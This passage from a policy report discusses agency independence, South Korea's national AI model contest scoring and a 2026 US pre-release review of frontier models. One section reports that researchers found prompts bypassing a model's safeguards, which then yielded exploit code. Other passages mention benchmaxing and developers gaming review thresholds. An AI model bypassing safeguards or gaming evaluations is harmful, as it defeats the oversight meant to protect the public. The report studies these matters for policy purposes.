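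Agencies were once given permanent income, such as licence fees, partly to make them independent, so that they did not rely on Congress's yearly budget. If the president directs the agency anyway, that income mainly frees the president from Congress. A legislature worried about presidential control therefore has more reason to approve the compute office's budget every year and attach conditions to it.

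Congress may also create an independent agency to assist with its own work. The majority in *Slaughter* accepted such agencies, and it distinguished investigating and informing from enforcing the law. An office that answered to Congress could test models, inspect how the executive awarded chips and publish its findings, as long as it gave no orders. *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Control Over Independent Agencies* (2026), a note by the law firm K&L Gates, describes the scope for such agencies as narrow.

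### Private bodies as an alternative

Private bodies might be independent of the president even if government bodies can't be. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman proposes separating the measurement of AI systems from decisions about them. Accredited private testers would measure how dangerous a model is, using standards set by Congress or through federal rulemaking, and report to a scientific centre in the Commerce Department. Elected and accountable officials would decide what to do with the findings. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this idea. The testers would resemble financial auditors and are broadly similar to the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act.

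The separation is also legally important because US courts limit how much public power Congress can give to a private body. In 2020, for example, Congress let a private corporation propose and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety in horse racing. The Fifth Circuit appeals court struck the scheme down in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not control the rules, and Congress then gave the FTC power to change them. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026) reported that the court ruled against the scheme again on 11 June 2026, this time over enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* finds the appeals courts divided on that point. Oklahoma has asked the Supreme Court to take up the question, and the Department of Justice responded in August in its *Brief for the Federal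 Respondents* (2026).

Private testers who only measure would probably be safe under either view, but testers who could grant or refuse a training licence would not. A government that follows testers' results only when it likes them has lost very little freedom. In 2026, the administration restricted Anthropic's models under export law, and Freedman's plan would not require it to wait for a test before doing so again.

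The plan also needs somebody to accredit the testers. Freedman expects a tester that loses its independence to lose its accreditation. But if Commerce Department officials decide that, the president can dismiss them for it. A tester whose whole business depends on accreditation would have reason to please those officials, as well as the developers who pay for its tests. Congress could help by letting testers publish results without permission, allowing accreditation to be withdrawn only on listed grounds, and giving testers a right to challenge a withdrawal in court. Test results would then be harder to suppress, though the president would still control the decision.

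### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU law requires some of the independence from government that US law now forbids. In a 2010 case against Germany, the EU's Court of Justice held that the bodies supervising data protection must be free even from ordinary government oversight. Germany objected that this was undemocratic. The Court answered that parliament may still appoint the bodies' leaders, set their powers by law and require reports, and that courts can review the bodies' decisions. In 2014 the Court ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection supervisor's six-year term early when it replaced the office with a new one.

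The EU has not given the bodies that control access to compute the same protection. The office that oversees general-purpose AI models is part of the European Commission. Commissioners may not take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can remove them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. EuroHPC's governing board, which includes the participating governments, appoints its director. Governments therefore share influence over EuroHPC, but no single government can easily dismiss its director.

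In the UK, ministers appoint the leaders of most arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that operate at some distance from a ministry. The law on UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, divides funding decisions in a way that would also suit compute. Ministers may direct how the funder allocates its money, but they must have regard to the Haldane principle, under which decisions on individual proposals are best made after an evaluation of their quality, for example by peer reviewers. Under similar rules for compute, a minister could allocate 3,000 chips to medicine but would have difficulty choosing which hospital received them.

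British arrangements depend heavily on ministers' restraint. In January 2025 the government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers and large technology companies, with an interim chair who had run Amazon's British business. The government wanted more emphasis on economic growth, but Parliament had not changed the authority's mandate.

### Does legal independence change behaviour?

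Both sides assume that legal protection affects what officials do. Fabrizio Gilardi's *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005) scored regulators in 17 European countries and seven sectors from 0 to 1 on matters such as the length of the head's term, the rules on dismissal and the source of the budget. Regulators of markets such as telecoms tended to score higher than those in fields such as food safety. That fits Majone's theory, since investors in telephone networks need long-term commitments, but scores taken from statutes can't show how officials behave.

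In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop used turnover among agency heads as a sign of political interference. They found that agencies with more legal independence were also more independent in practice, and that the strength of a country's rule of law mattered too. Politicians can respond, however, by choosing appointees more carefully. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied over 700 senior appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013, and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job where the agency had more legal independence.

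A public body can also be independent by convention, without protection in statute. Gorsuch pointed out that the law creating the Securities and Exchange Commission never protected its members from dismissal, although presidents and courts long acted as if it did. Such a convention can end as soon as one president ignores it.

There is less evidence on results. In a 2018 study of competition authorities in about 30 OECD countries, Koop and Hanretty found that those with more legal independence received better ratings for the quality of their work. Authorities with heavier duties to report and explain did not receive worse ratings, which is encouraging for anyone who wants both independence and accountability. But the ratings came from a specialist publication that draws on the opinions of competition professionals, who may simply prefer agencies that politicians leave alone.

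Central banks have the longest record. A 1993 article by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Average inflation was about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relationship with independence. A 1992 study of 72 countries by Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that legal independence was associated with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the actual turnover of central bank governors was a better guide.

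Even for central banks, it is uncertain whether independence causes low inflation, because countries whose citizens hate inflation may both create independent central banks and keep prices stable. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence had little effect once they accounted for other differences between countries. But Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan's 2010 review of 59 studies found a relationship in rich countries after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

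These findings apply only partly to compute. Most people agree that high inflation is bad, and governments measure it every month, so a Federal Reserve governor's 14-year term covers 168 monthly figures. But South Korea's contest began with only five teams, and the eliminated teams leave no results for comparison. An independent allocator could therefore perform badly for years before anyone could prove it.

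Research on public spending is closer to the problem of awarding chips. In a 2010 article, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell used data on nearly every US domestic spending programme to compare each district with itself over 24 years. They found that districts received more federal money when their representative belonged to the president's party. The finding supports keeping politicians away from individual awards, but it can't establish that a protected board would have spent the money more fairly, especially if the same politicians chose its members.

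## Setting criteria and scoring applicants, with South Korea as the worked example

Even a board that no politician can dismiss has to choose between applicants, and a common method is to score each application against several criteria, add up the points and fund the highest totals. Someone has to decide what to measure, how much each measurement counts and how to turn it into points, so the method is less neutral than it looks. South Korea's contest is a useful example because the Ministry of Science and ICT published every team's scores in August 2026, so anyone can recalculate the result under different rules.

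### Two teams out, one in, one out

In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It planned to cut one at each stage until two remained. It announced the first results in January 2026. Teams could earn up to 40 points on benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), 35 from an expert panel and 25 from users' ratings. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), LG came first with 90.2 points and the five teams averaged 79.7.

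The ministry then cut two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Besides scoring the teams, it had a pass-or-fail rule that they must design and train their models from scratch. Naver had kept the existing weights of its video and audio encoders, the components that turn video and sound into numbers a language model can process. Naver argued that it had an encoder of its own and that the borrowed part was minor. Ryu, the vice minister, said the ministry did not consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation began. Ryu also promised more detailed guidelines on what "from scratch" meant, though they would have been more useful to Naver before the evaluation.

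To fill the gap, the ministry ran an extra selection, which the teams it had just cut could also enter, and Motif won the place. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that this change to the original rules drew criticism. Motif started later than the others, though the ministry had promised the newcomer the same amount of time and chips.

For the second evaluation, the ministry based 25 of the 40 benchmark points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines nine tests of skills such as coding, office work and scientific reasoning. When the scores became public on 13 August, Motif had 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Seo (2026) notes in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* that LG had led the January benchmarks with 33.6 points out of 40. On 18 August the ministry announced that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage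 would continue and that Motif was eliminated.

### How the ministry turned judgements into points

Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the full results:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| National benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
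| Expert panel | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Professional users | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| General public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

For the index, the ministry divided each score by 100 and multiplied it by 25. Motif's unrounded score was 47.4, which gives 11.85, or 11.9 after rounding. Han and Kim (2026), in *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo*, had calculated 11.75 from the rounded score of 47.

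The national benchmark comes from a government agency and covers skills such as mathematics, Korean and safety. It is less clear how the ministry converts raw totals into points. Upstage had a higher raw total than SK Telecom, 732.4 against 728.7, but received fewer points. Scaling the totals proportionally would have kept Upstage ahead, so the ministry must have added a further step, unless one of the figures is wrong.

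The expert panel had ten outside members: five academics, three people from industry and two from research institutes. Over about five days they read each team's documents and questioned the team. They awarded up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for the model's wider impact. The ministry dropped the highest and lowest of the ten scores for each team and averaged the other eight.

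This method, called a trimmed mean, limits the damage one hostile or over-friendly judge can do. If nine judges give a team 28 and one gives it 10, the ordinary average is 26.2, but the trimmed mean is 28. The method offers much less protection when several judges share a prejudice. If two of the ten judges give the team 10, the trimmed mean drops to 25.75.

The 49 professional users were heads of AI start-ups, and a separate panel had 185 members of the public. Both groups tried each model on its team's website and rated it from 1 to 5. The ministry added up each team's ratings and divided the sum by the highest possible total. SK Telecom, for example, received 189 of a possible 245 from the professionals, which gives 11.6 points out of 15.

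A criterion's weight is only a rough guide to how much it affects the result. The experts had the most points to give, but their highest and lowest scores were only 2.4 points apart. The users had 25 points to give, and their scores for SK Telecom and Motif were 5 points apart, so the users' scores separated the teams about twice as much as the experts' scores did.

### One division changes who goes out

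Motif asked why its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points. The lead shrank because index scores were divided by 100 when they were converted to marks out of 25. No team came near 100 on the index, so all four scored between 7.8 and 11.9 out of 25. On the national benchmark, every team earned more than 80% of the available points.

If the ministry had instead given the full 25 points to the team with the best index score and scored the others in proportion, Motif would have received 25, Upstage 19.7 (25 × 37.4 / 47.4), SK Telecom 18.5 and LG 16.4. With every other score unchanged, the totals would have been 80.3 for SK Telecom, 80.2 for Upstage, 78.9 for Motif and 77.6 for LG, so LG would have been eliminated and Motif would have kept its chips.

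The result depends on which index score, F, earns full marks. Motif led LG by 16.4 on the index and trailed it by 7.3 points on everything else, so Motif finishes ahead if 25 × 16.4 / F is more than 7.3, which is true when F is below about 56. The ministry set F at 100. The leading model's score would also have been a natural choice, because the ministry had based the contest's 95% target on the world's leading models. If that score was below 56 in August, using it as F would have kept Motif in the contest.

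That doesn't make the ministry's rule wrong, because dividing by the best score makes each team's points depend on who else has entered. With Motif in the contest, SK Telecom and Upstage are practically level. If Motif had never joined, Upstage would have the best index score and would beat SK Telecom by 0.3 points, although neither model had changed. Dividing by 100 avoids this problem. Switching to the best score for only one criterion is also hard to justify, and when all five parts use the best score as full marks, Motif is last again, by 0.6 points.

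The table compares these results with those of two changes to the weights.

| Method | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Team that goes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry's | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | Motif |
| Index as a share of the best score | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 78.9 | LG |
| All five parts as a share of the best score | 93.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 89.7 | Motif |
| Five points moved from users to the index | 68.5 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 65.3 | Motif |
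| No user ratings (total out of 75) | 51.5 | 51.8 | 50.1 | 51.7 | LG |

To save Motif by changing only the weights, the ministry would have had to move about nine of the users' 25 points to the index. The decision was therefore fairly robust to changes in the weights, but a test that varied only the weights would have missed the problem with the scale.

The user ratings mattered more than the ministry's first account suggested. In the interview that Ahn published, Ryu told reporters that the public's ratings had not affected which team was eliminated and that it was hard to call any one part decisive. Ryu was right about the public's ratings. Motif would still have been last without them, or without the professionals' ratings, but it would have come second without both. The user ratings are the only one of the evaluation's three main parts whose removal changes which team is eliminated.

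It therefore matters that users knew which company had made each model. Motif argued that people may rate a famous company's product more kindly. Motif needed 3.2 more points to catch LG, so this bias would have to explain about two-thirds of LG's 4.8-point lead in user ratings. That is possible, but Upstage, also a start-up, finished only 0.8 points behind LG with users. The websites could also explain the gap. Each team provided its own, so a company with fewer than 30 staff could have lost points for a clumsy page even if its model was good.

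### The ministry's defence

According to Kim, the ministry replied that it had settled the criteria with the four teams over several meetings rather than imposing them, and that it had announced the final version and received no objections before the evaluation began. Motif's rivals supported the ministry's account. In *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), an employee of one rival says Motif would have stayed silent if it had passed.

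There is a strong argument for holding teams to rules they accepted in advance. If a team can accept the rules and dispute them only after losing, every loser gets a second chance. Agreement in advance also counts for more than agreement afterwards, because no team can yet be sure which rule will help it.

But the teams may have agreed only that the index was worth 25 points, not that 100 would earn full marks. The day after the announcement, Park (2026), in *[Op-Ed] Three-Way Race for the Top Spot*, wrote that the government had not disclosed how it converted raw scores. Han and Kim also question whether it had shared the formula sufficiently with the teams. If the teams did know the formula, Motif's complaint about the scale is much weaker.

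Another problem with writing the rules with contestants is that only the surviving teams help write the next set. Seo (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*, reports that the remaining teams wanted benchmarks to count for less in the third evaluation. All three had scored well below Motif on the index, and Motif was no longer in the competition to argue the opposite. The ministry can still learn a lot from contestants, but it should publish what each of them asked for.

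After the January evaluation, the ministry raised the expert panel's points for use and wider impact from 10 to 15. It argued that these points and the users' 25 points reflected the project's purpose. A government that wants hospitals and factories to use its models has good reason to ask whether people find them useful. Park objects that much of what the experts praised was business strategy, such as Upstage's link with the web portal Daum and its work with a South Korean chip company.

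Which side is right depends on what the contest was for. If the aim was to approach the world's best models, Motif had come closest. If it was to get South Korean AI into wide use, the other three had a better case. The government wanted both, so the scoring weights determined which aim took priority. Under the test for dividing work between politicians and an agency, that choice belonged to elected politicians.

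Usefulness is also hard to measure. The National Assembly's research service recommended looking at actual use and market share, but Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까* that there is little objective data on who uses South Korean models. Experts consulted for *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (Seo, 2026) suggested measuring response times and running costs, and recording which version of each model and website the users had tried. Others could check this information, unlike a rating from 1 to 5.

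The ministry described its criteria as a "moving target" that it adjusts every six months. It has reason to, because a fixed test invites "benchmaxing", which means tuning a model to score well on a particular test. Rivals accused Motif of benchmaxing because it had worked with AfterQuery, an American supplier of training data. Motif answered that the work was meant to make its model better at carrying out tasks. Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation, though people in the industry pointed out that the firm sees only a model's outputs and not its training data.

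If the criteria change between stages, teams may have to train before they know how the ministry will judge them. The government promised the three finalists chips for the second half of 2026. At the start of October an official said that the ministry was still discussing the third evaluation's criteria with them, according to Ahn (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. A team can't redo a training run of several months just because the scoring has changed. The ministry could publish the scoring weights and formulas at the start of each stage, while keeping the test questions secret and changing them each time.

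### The objection and its outcome

Motif at first accepted its elimination and then changed its mind, as Yoo (2026) describes in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*. It filed an objection on 25 August and announced it two days later. It asked for the detailed scores, an account of how the experts had judged the models, and an answer on whether the users had known who made each model, but it did not ask to return to the contest.

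Until then, the ministry had published averages, gaps and the highest score in each part. It said it wanted to protect companies from harm. This was a reasonable worry, given the stigma that Ryu later acknowledged, but the secrecy achieved little in this case because the index scores were already public and Edaily had printed Motif's total on the day of the announcement. The ministry released the full table on the evening of 27 August, after the other teams had agreed.

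The formal objection achieved less. An official said the review would mainly look for unfairness in procedure and form, according to Seo (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*. That left little room to ask whether dividing by 100 was a sensible choice. On 10 September the government agency that handled the objection told Motif it had failed. Motif had attached a six-page statement and received only the word "dismissed", as Edaily reported in *[단독] 6장 입장문 냈는데…독파모 이의제기에 돌아온 정부 답변은 ‘기각’ 한줄* (2026). According to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*, the notice contained no findings on the points Motif had raised, though the ministry promised to explain its reasoning separately.

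In Bovens's terms, Motif had a right to complain but hardly a forum, because the ministry and its agency had run the evaluation and also decided whether it had been fair. Apart from one word added through the formal procedure, the table that let outsiders check the result came from public pressure and the rivals' consent.

The objection may still affect the next evaluation. Since the first evaluation, the ministry had refused to hide the models' names because users could work out from the answers which model they were using. In November, however, it was discussing with the teams whether to hide both company and model names, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*.

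### A larger programme before the contest ends

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, also questioned the contest on the day the ministry released the scores, asking whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI trends changed every three to six months. By late September there were reports that the ministry might drop the final evaluation, but Bae said it would go ahead, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

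In October the ministry set out its plans for the 4.7 trillion won frontier programme, with 3.9 trillion for GPUs and 800 billion for training data. The government would buy shares instead of giving grants, so that the public could share in any returns.

The ministry first planned to give this programme to the contest's two finalists. Bae told a parliamentary hearing that it changed the plan because giving them 10,000 GPUs or more, after awards of about 1,000, could look like favouritism, as Seo (2026) reports in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. Any company can now apply through a separate call. This was the right decision, because the original plan would have turned the 2026 evaluations into a qualifying round for an award about ten times larger, which nobody had mentioned when Naver and Motif competed.

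The old scores may still influence the new programme. The ministry originally promised the two finalists 1,000 GPUs each throughout 2027, and Nam reports that they can choose between joining the frontier programme and continuing with models for particular industries. Ryu was also considering whether to give them an advantage in the selection, because they had relied on the government's promises. In August only 4.8 points separated first place from last. If the next contest is equally close, a five-point bonus would decide it, and a company could receive that bonus because of the division by 100.

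The ministry planned to open the call once the National Assembly passed the budget in December and to choose the winners around February, when the third evaluation ends (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). That leaves about two months to run a contest for several times the money.

### Scoring that outsiders can check

The ministry could have avoided much of the August dispute by making its choices in a different order. A body should begin with its purpose and derive the weights from it. The National Compute Office might decide that the hospitals' model should mainly serve the doctors who will use it, and so give 50 points for usefulness and 20 for benchmarks. It should publish its reason for these weights and the whole formula, including the score that earns full marks, how it combines the judges' scores and how it handles ties.

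Before it opens applications, the office can test the formula on ten existing models with public benchmark scores, inventing plausible ratings for the other criteria and calculating the ranking. It would then repeat the calculation with every reasonable alternative, such as changing the scale, moving each weight up and down by five points, leaving out one criterion at a time, and using an ordinary average in place of a trimmed mean. If one choice keeps changing who wins, officials should discuss it while nobody knows whom it will favour.

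The test is worth repeating on the real scores with the same list of alternatives, because without a fixed list every losing team will propose a formula under which it wins. If the last funded team and the first unfunded one change places under any of the alternatives, the office can treat the result as a tie and follow a rule it announced earlier, such as funding both or asking a second panel. In South Korea, LG and Motif would have counted as tied. Keeping both for the third stage would have cost another 40 billion won for chips, while thousands of government GPUs were idle.

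The office can avoid arguments about secrecy by requiring applicants to agree that their scores will be published. Naming the judges is harder. One of Motif's rivals argued that judges could not serve again once their names were public, and that South Korea has few suitable experts. The office can instead publish each judge's scores without names and explain how it chose the judges and checked them for conflicts of interest. Park lists nine disclosures that someone in the industry had requested, including these and the order in which users saw the models.

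Applicants also need time to object before the office gives the chips away. In January, the South Korean ministry let the three surviving teams start at once because leased chips would otherwise have sat idle. But an objection from Motif, in fourth place, would have threatened only LG, in third. SK Telecom and Upstage could have started their third stage immediately while someone outside the ministry spent 15 days on Motif's case. At 40 billion won for six months, leaving LG's chips unused for those 15 days would have cost about 3.3 billion won, or $2.5 million. LG could have made up the time with an extension of the same length.

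## Publishing decisions and reasons when security is involved

When Motif formally objected in South Korea, the ministry's only answer was "dismissed". It could easily have given its reasons, because the scores contained no dangerous secrets. Refusals on security grounds are harder to explain, because a full explanation might show an attacker how to misuse a model or expose an informant. But officials can also use security as an excuse to give no reasons. The United States faced this problem in 2026, when it began reviewing frontier models before release without publishing the rules.

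### What reasons let people check

A duty to give reasons requires an official to write down which rule applied, what the facts were and how they led to the decision. If the National Compute Office refuses the hospitals' request for 2,000 chips without giving a reason, the hospitals can't tell whether to fix something, apply elsewhere or complain. If the office writes that outside contractors could copy the finished model, the hospitals can tighten access or show that the office is mistaken.

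Courts also need the written reasons for a decision. Since the 1940s, US courts have judged an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, so government lawyers can't defend it with a better reason they came up with later. A legislature learns more from reading many decisions together. If the public body refuses 40 applicants in a year for poor security and 35 of them are universities, the legislature might fund better security at universities or ask whether the body wrote its standard with companies in mind.

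Having to write reasons may make officials more careful, though they can learn to produce standard paragraphs that fit any refusal. A useful reason includes a fact that, if different, would have changed the decision.

American law generally requires agencies to state brief grounds when they refuse a written application, but Congress exempted export controls from this requirement. The export rules partly fill the gap. When the Commerce Department intends to refuse an export licence, it sends the applicant the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the considerations behind the decision. The applicant then has 20 days to reply. This procedure doesn't help a company that learns by letter that it now needs a licence for something it was already selling.

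### What secrecy can properly protect

Publishing some information about a security review would do harm. If officials test a model's hacking ability with 50 tasks and publish the tasks, a developer can train the model to fail them while keeping the ability. The review may also find flaws in widely used software, which attackers could exploit before anyone fixed them. If officials learned of an attempted theft from an informant, disclosing it could expose that person. A company that expects the government to leak its designs also has good reason not to volunteer a model for review.

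Each of these arguments is a reason to withhold a particular piece of information, often only for a while. A software flaw stops being sensitive once most users have installed the fix, and a test task once officials retire it. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that classification should cover specific technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. The one difficult case is a model that its developer hasn't announced, where the government can wait until the announcement to publish anything.

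### From an executive order to an unpublished framework

The American review governs the release of models and does not decide who may train them, but a body that licensed training or awarded chips would face the same conflict between protecting security and explaining its decisions.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and limited access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

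On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. Under section 3(c), the order does not create a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

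On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model to the public as Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and to Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, which had fewer. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had given the government a preview. In the same week, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links the instruction to concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

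On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The US had never before used such controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The controls covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had no way to screen out these users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same work. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks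 harmless programming requests more often.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown began. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the bypass as minor, but without a published standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify a shutdown, outsiders can't judge whether this one did.

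OpenAI was the next company affected. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). By mid-July, Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of trusted partners needed government approval, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

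Officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. Even so, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Outsiders know about Trump's AI framework mostly from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access to them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes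 these employees to be the developer's own staff. If so, the review could slow development, because a laboratory that uses its newest model to help build the next would lose some of that help for up to 30 days.

The White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Democrats in Congress pressed for answers in October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026), and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. A November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would instead have federal agencies publish AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities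 by hazard.

### The administration's case

There are good arguments for a voluntary review with classified tests. A mandatory licence would have needed statutory authority, as the law and policy journal Just Security points out, and the order doesn't invoke a statute. A voluntary scheme could start at once, and models with new hacking abilities were already arriving.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defences while keeping the American lead in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a review could give agencies time to look for offensive and defensive uses of a model before its release, so they may detect vulnerabilities earlier. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about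 models in federal systems gives hackers an attractive target, so the government has reason to guard whatever it collects.

The benchmark also measures a model's ability directly, unlike a compute threshold. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this a sounder basis for review than President Biden's 2023 order. Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder for developers to train a model just to score well on them.

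Informal decisions can also be fast. The government cleared GPT-5.6 in 12 days, while an ordinary federal rule takes months or years. HSF Kramer suggests that Anthropic's cooperation may have brought a quicker result than a lawsuit would have.

These arguments support classified tests, but they do little to justify an unpublished framework. Under the order, the framework was supposed to cover mostly procedural matters, such as access, confidentiality and the choice of partners, and publishing a procedural detail such as a time limit doesn't help anyone attack a power station.

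### A licence without rules

Critics across the political spectrum agree with the Cato Institute that the review works as a licence. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concedes that no single step created a licence but argues that the steps together did. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order was really setting up an involuntary approval regime, and that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed this.

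After 12 June, OpenAI knew that the Commerce Department could shut down a rival's product in 90 minutes, so it had good reason to treat a request for a limited launch as an instruction. The disclaimer in section 3(c) of the order gives developers little protection, because it covers only what that section authorises, while section 5 leaves every department's existing powers, including export controls, unchanged. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

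The Center for American Progress goes further and says the administration punishes companies that don't comply. The evidence for that is weaker, because Anthropic had given the government a preview before it imposed the controls. The episode is better evidence that cooperation doesn't protect a developer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had refused a review, so the penalty for refusing is still unknown. Both cases also came before the framework was finished, and officials may have become more predictable since.

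The arrangement gives developers many of the burdens of a licence but few of its protections. A licensed company can read its conditions and knows when it has met them. Here, even the threshold for coverage is classified, and officials share it with developers "as appropriate".

Smaller developers have the least information. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that large companies received. Nolan reports that some companies are unsure whether they could submit an open model, and that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. A secret rule can therefore favour large companies even if nobody intends it to.

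### Public thresholds and closed tests

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, and proposes publishing the thresholds but keeping the test methods closed. Export controls have worked this way for decades. Under rules from 2023, the US government controls exports of data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, which Nvidia can calculate before making any chips.

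A reviewer could use a public threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP of training compute, to decide who must submit a model. Tests would then decide what happens to the model, because nobody can calculate its hacking ability from its training compute. The public rule would describe the dangerous ability in words, for instance breaking into a defended company network without human help, and give the pass mark, so only the test tasks would stay secret.

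If officials restrict any model that completes more than 10 of 50 unpublished test tasks, a developer could write its own tasks from the public description. The developer could plan a launch with some confidence if its model completed 3 of 50, and would know to add safeguards first if the model completed 25. Chance matters near the limit, because a model that succeeds at 20% of such tasks would complete 10 on average but often anywhere from 7 to 13. Borderline models therefore need testing on a second set of tasks. Officials could also publish old tasks after a year so that outside researchers could judge the quality of the tests.

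A developer can still aim to finish just below a public threshold, or pass the review and then improve the model with further training, so De Mooy would have reviewers assess the model again after a material change. Officials should also define "material" in writing.

### A clock with a default

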